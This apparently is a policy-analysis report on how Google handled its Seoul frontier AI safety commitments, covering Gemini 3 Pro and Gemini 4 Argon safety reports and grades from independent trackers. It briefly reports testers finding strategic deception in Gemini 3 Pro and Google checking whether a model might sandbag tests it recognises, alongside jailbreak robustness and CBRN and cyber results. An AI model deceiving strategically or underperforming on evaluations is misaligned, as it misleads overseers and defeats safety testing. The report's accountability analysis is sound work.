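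Google published some of the testers' less favorable findings. One group found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare cases, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. Another group rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades. Testers of chemical and biological risks found that the model could save time for people with technical training but gave others little help and sometimes hindered them.

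Google judged the model acceptable to deploy because it ran its full set of early warning tests and found that the model had reached no CCL. It did not have to show that its safeguards could contain a model above a CCL, so the release did not test the hardest promise in the commitments, which is to hold back a model whose risk remains too high.

The cyber result was the closest to a CCL. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and stayed above the alert threshold. Google had expected these challenges to become too easy and commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate complete attacks. The model completed none of them, and Google concluded that it was below the CCL. Replacing a test once a model solves nearly all of it is good practice. But Google described the new results as preliminary and published few details, so outsiders had to take much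 of its conclusion on trust.

The biology result is harder to interpret because Google had changed the threshold. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CBRN alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL itself. After further analysis, Google concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and showed no significant change on a virology test, but Google reported that it was below the alert threshold.

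Version 3.0 of the Framework measures expected real-world harm, whereas Google had previously concentrated on capability. The old CBRN threshold referred to a "mass casualty event", and the new one refers to harm "at severe scale". Google explained the change publicly, as the commitments require, and kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution. Still, the report does not show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have triggered the old alert.

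### Gemini 4 Argon: a release in two stages

Google released Gemini 4 Argon more cautiously. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026, but Google withheld it from the public at first, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were a select group of cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they could use the model without its usual guardrails. Kavukcuoglu announced the general release on 13 October in a second post with the same main title.

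Google DeepMind dated its safety report October 2026, without giving a day, so the defenders apparently had the model before the report came out. The gap is small and would not count against Google under the parliamentarians' definition of deployment, which depends on public access. The report probably came out in time for the general release, since *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety on the same day.

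The report is more than 90 pages long, over five times the length of the April 2025 update for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind assesses the model against the CCLs for CBRN, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, and includes a section on independent external testing for each. For CBRN, the company also considers whether the model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which would make a reassuring result unreliable.

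In the report, Google DeepMind also examines whether the safeguards cover the relevant cyber and CBRN requests and how well they withstand jailbreaks. How well the safeguards work matters more than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro because version 3.1 of the Framework bases release on residual risk.

Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, a finding directly relevant to the acceleration CCL. It also found that the model was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

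## How independent trackers scored Google

No government has said whether Google kept the pledge, so the published verdicts come from non-profits. Their results range from "fulfilled" to 20%, mostly because they measured different things.

### The tracker built for the pledge

The Seoul Commitment Tracker is the only one of these report cards devoted to the commitments. Tyler Johnston launched it on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened and the frameworks were due. Johnston split the commitments into five components, gave each of the sixteen original signatories a verdict of fulfilled, partial or unfulfilled, and added a letter grade.

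The Midas Project (2025), which Johnston runs, announced the overall results nine days later. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to publicly fulfil every component. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

The announcement does not give Google an individual verdict or letter grade. It establishes only that Google's grade was no higher than a B-. A secondary listing has Google as "fulfilled", which is consistent with the announcement because Google is not named there among the companies that fell short.

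A company could fulfil every component and still get a mediocre grade, because the letter grade reflects the policy's quality. The Midas Project credited Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with addressing dangers that safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons and deceptive alignment. It also found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete.

Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them one opinionated view of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. Johnston's objection to Google's conditional clause is also in tension with a "fulfilled" verdict.

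The February results came five weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they can show what Google had promised on paper under paragraphs I to VI, but not how it behaved afterwards. By August 2025, when Google told Nolan that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments, those results were no longer enough to support the claim.

The Future of Life Institute later checked the same pledge, in November 2025. It recorded that Google DeepMind had signed and had published a framework, but that the extent of implementation was "not clear", which was a fair description of what outsiders could tell at the time. It marked Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks "substantially implemented", but based this on the companies' own survey answers. There is reason to be cautious about such answers, since the institute's experts gave xAI a D overall that winter.

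### The AI Safety Index

The Seoul pledge is one of 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety more broadly. The institute's staff gather evidence from public documents, news reports and a company survey, which Google DeepMind answered. Outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know.

The summer 2026 panel had seven members, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and David Krueger, a founding research director at UK AISI. They graded against absolute standards instead of ranking the companies, and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed about Google.

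The table compares Google DeepMind's summer marks with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Part of the Seoul text it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | I and VIII |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C | II to VI |
| Governance and accountability | C- | C- | VI, loosely |
| Information sharing | C | B- | VII, loosely |
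| Current harms | C | C | The opening list, on marking AI-generated content |
| Existential safety | D | D | III, for controls on internal use |
| **Overall** | **C (2.08)** | **C (2.01)** | |

The small fall in the overall score means little, because the institute had added two indicators and a new panellist. Google came third in both editions. The panel had given it a C- in July 2025.

The overall grade also covers much that Google never promised at Seoul. The panel considered military contracts and lawsuits over deaths allegedly linked to chatbots. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. However, these extra subjects do not explain Google's middling grade. Leaving out current harms and existential safety would raise its summer average only to about 2.2, based on the letter marks.

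Google's better mark for information sharing is weak evidence that it had become more open about testing. The domain's ten indicators include policy lobbying and whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a model. Google got a B- even though it published neither its system prompts nor a specification of how its models should behave.

The risk assessment mark is more relevant. Future of Life Institute reviewers put Google slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI for the detail in its model cards, and far ahead of most other companies. They criticised the lack of a formal audit of its safety tests, and argued that paying outside testers limits their independence. They also found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models under review. These controlled experiments measure how much a model helps people cause harm. The Seoul text requires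 neither audits nor trials of this kind, so Google can lose marks here without having broken paragraph I.

On safety frameworks, reviewers praised Google's use of RAND's security levels but criticised "a lack of clear decision-making authority". The same lack makes paragraph VI hard to check.

### The retreat from promises to pause

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. The finding is relevant to paragraph IV, which requires a halt in the extreme case.

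The main report offers little evidence about Google on this point. One reviewer said Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its Framework, but the report does not quote the wording that changed. The criticism is consistent with version 3.1, which lacks the promise on development, but it does not show whether Google announced the change and gave reasons for it.

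It is also unclear how much the retreat affected Google's grade. Google's mark for safety frameworks fell from C+ to C between the two editions. Anthropic's rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer thought its retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, compares company frameworks with practice in established high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In July 2025 it gave Google DeepMind a score of 20%, according to TIME. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and xAI 18%. Google's score was still about 20% in October 2025, which SaferAI calls "very weak".

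SaferAI's researchers set out the method in a later round of scoring, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies' documents. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

The method starts from a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. The company should turn this into pairs of measurable thresholds. When a model's risk indicator passes a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. If they can't, the company should pause development or deployment until they do. This is close to what paragraphs II to IV of the Seoul text describe, but much more exact, since the text doesn't require companies to state a probability.

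Google did especially badly on setting a risk tolerance. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an evidence sheet with SaferAI's July scores, gives Google 3% for this, compared with 31% for the dimension as a whole. Google got nothing for expressing a tolerance in numbers or for the process of choosing one. Risk tolerance carries 35% of the dimension's weight, so Google must have averaged about 46% on the rest.

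The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a companion sheet, gives Google 17%, including zero for open-ended testing to find unknown risks. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, so an overall score of 20% implies an average of about 16% across risk treatment and governance.

Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Google had done some good safety research but scored comparatively low because its policies contained few solid commitments. He also called the release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". A Google DeepMind spokesperson objected that such reports did not account for all of the company's safety work. Google's score had fallen since October 2024, although SaferAI attributed some of the changes in its ratings to a more detailed method.

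A score of 20% is less poor than it may look, because all the companies scored low. Stelling and colleagues found a median of 18% across twelve companies, with Anthropic highest at 34%. They calculated that a company combining the best practices of all twelve would reach only 51%, and accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Google's July figure can be compared only roughly with these later ones, but the comparison suggests that Google was close to the middle of a weak group.

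The 20% score is also out of date because it applies to version 2.0 of the Framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Those ratings are a better source for assessing version 3.1.

METR covers many of the same topics but does not score companies. The December 2025 edition of its comparison describes what twelve companies' policies have in common, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and deployment safeguards. Readers can use it to check whether an element of Google's Framework is unusual, but a company's inclusion does not mean that METR judged its policy adequate.

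### Why the scores diverge

Google's thresholds scored well or badly depending on what a tracker measured. Version 2.0 of the Framework, from February 2025, had CCLs and planned responses to them, which could satisfy a check that the promised elements were present. The Future of Life Institute panel later marked the Framework down because its thresholds were hard to measure, but weighed this against its strengths and gave it a C. SaferAI looked for a stated level of acceptable risk behind the thresholds and found almost nothing to credit.

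The choice of scale can reverse the order of companies. In July 2025, SaferAI rated Meta two points above Google, while the Future of Life Institute gave Google a C- and Meta a D. The same TIME article reported both results. Five months earlier, the Midas Project had named Meta as one of the companies that had not fulfilled the pledge.

| Assessment | Result for Google | Framework version | Paragraphs it helps to judge | What it cannot see |
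|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | "Fulfilled" in a secondary listing; letter grade not in the announcement | 2.0 | I to VI, as written promises | Gemini 2.5 Pro and everything after it |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | C (2.01) | 3.1 at the latest | I to VIII, mixed with other subjects | Undisclosed practice; anything after 3 June 2026 |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | 20% | 2.0 | Mainly II, III, IV and VI | Whether Google does what it has written |
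| METR, December 2025 | No grade | 3.0 | Mainly II, III, IV and VI | Whether the policies are good enough or Google follows them |

The dates of these assessments matter most for judging how Google releases models. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers evidence up to 8 November 2025, ten days before Google released Gemini 3 Pro with its safety results. The summer edition came out too early to cover Gemini 4 Argon. None of the grades in the table therefore takes account of Google's most detailed safety report.

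Google scored much higher, at least 60%, in a 2025 study of voluntary commitments. That study concerned the 2023 White House pledges, so its score should not be used to judge Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments.

### How much weight the grades can bear

All of these assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights. Stelling and colleagues list similar limits. They score whether a commitment is present, not its quality, and their scoring involves subjective judgment.

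These scores can reward a company for writing the right sentence. In SaferAI's July 2025 scores, xAI got 57% for setting a risk tolerance and Google got 3%, because xAI had put numbers on the risk it would accept. Few people would conclude that xAI was the safer company. A year later, the Future of Life Institute panel gave xAI an F and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

Google's complaint that the trackers miss some of its work is therefore reasonable, but stronger for some paragraphs of the commitments than for others. Google may assess risks under paragraph I, or secure its model weights under paragraph III, in ways that outsiders never see. But paragraphs VII and VIII are about telling the public what the company does, so if a tracker searches carefully and can't find that information, its absence counts against Google unless the exception for sensitive information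 applies.

A company's framework can also be a poor standard for judging the company. When the commitments came out, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* complained that people paid almost no attention to what such documents contained or whether companies followed them. In 2026 The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argued that others were grading companies against largely inadequate standards that the companies wrote themselves. The Seoul text permits this because it lets each company set its own thresholds. A vaguer Framework would be easier for Google to follow, so a tracker that checks only whether Google followed it would give Google a better result.
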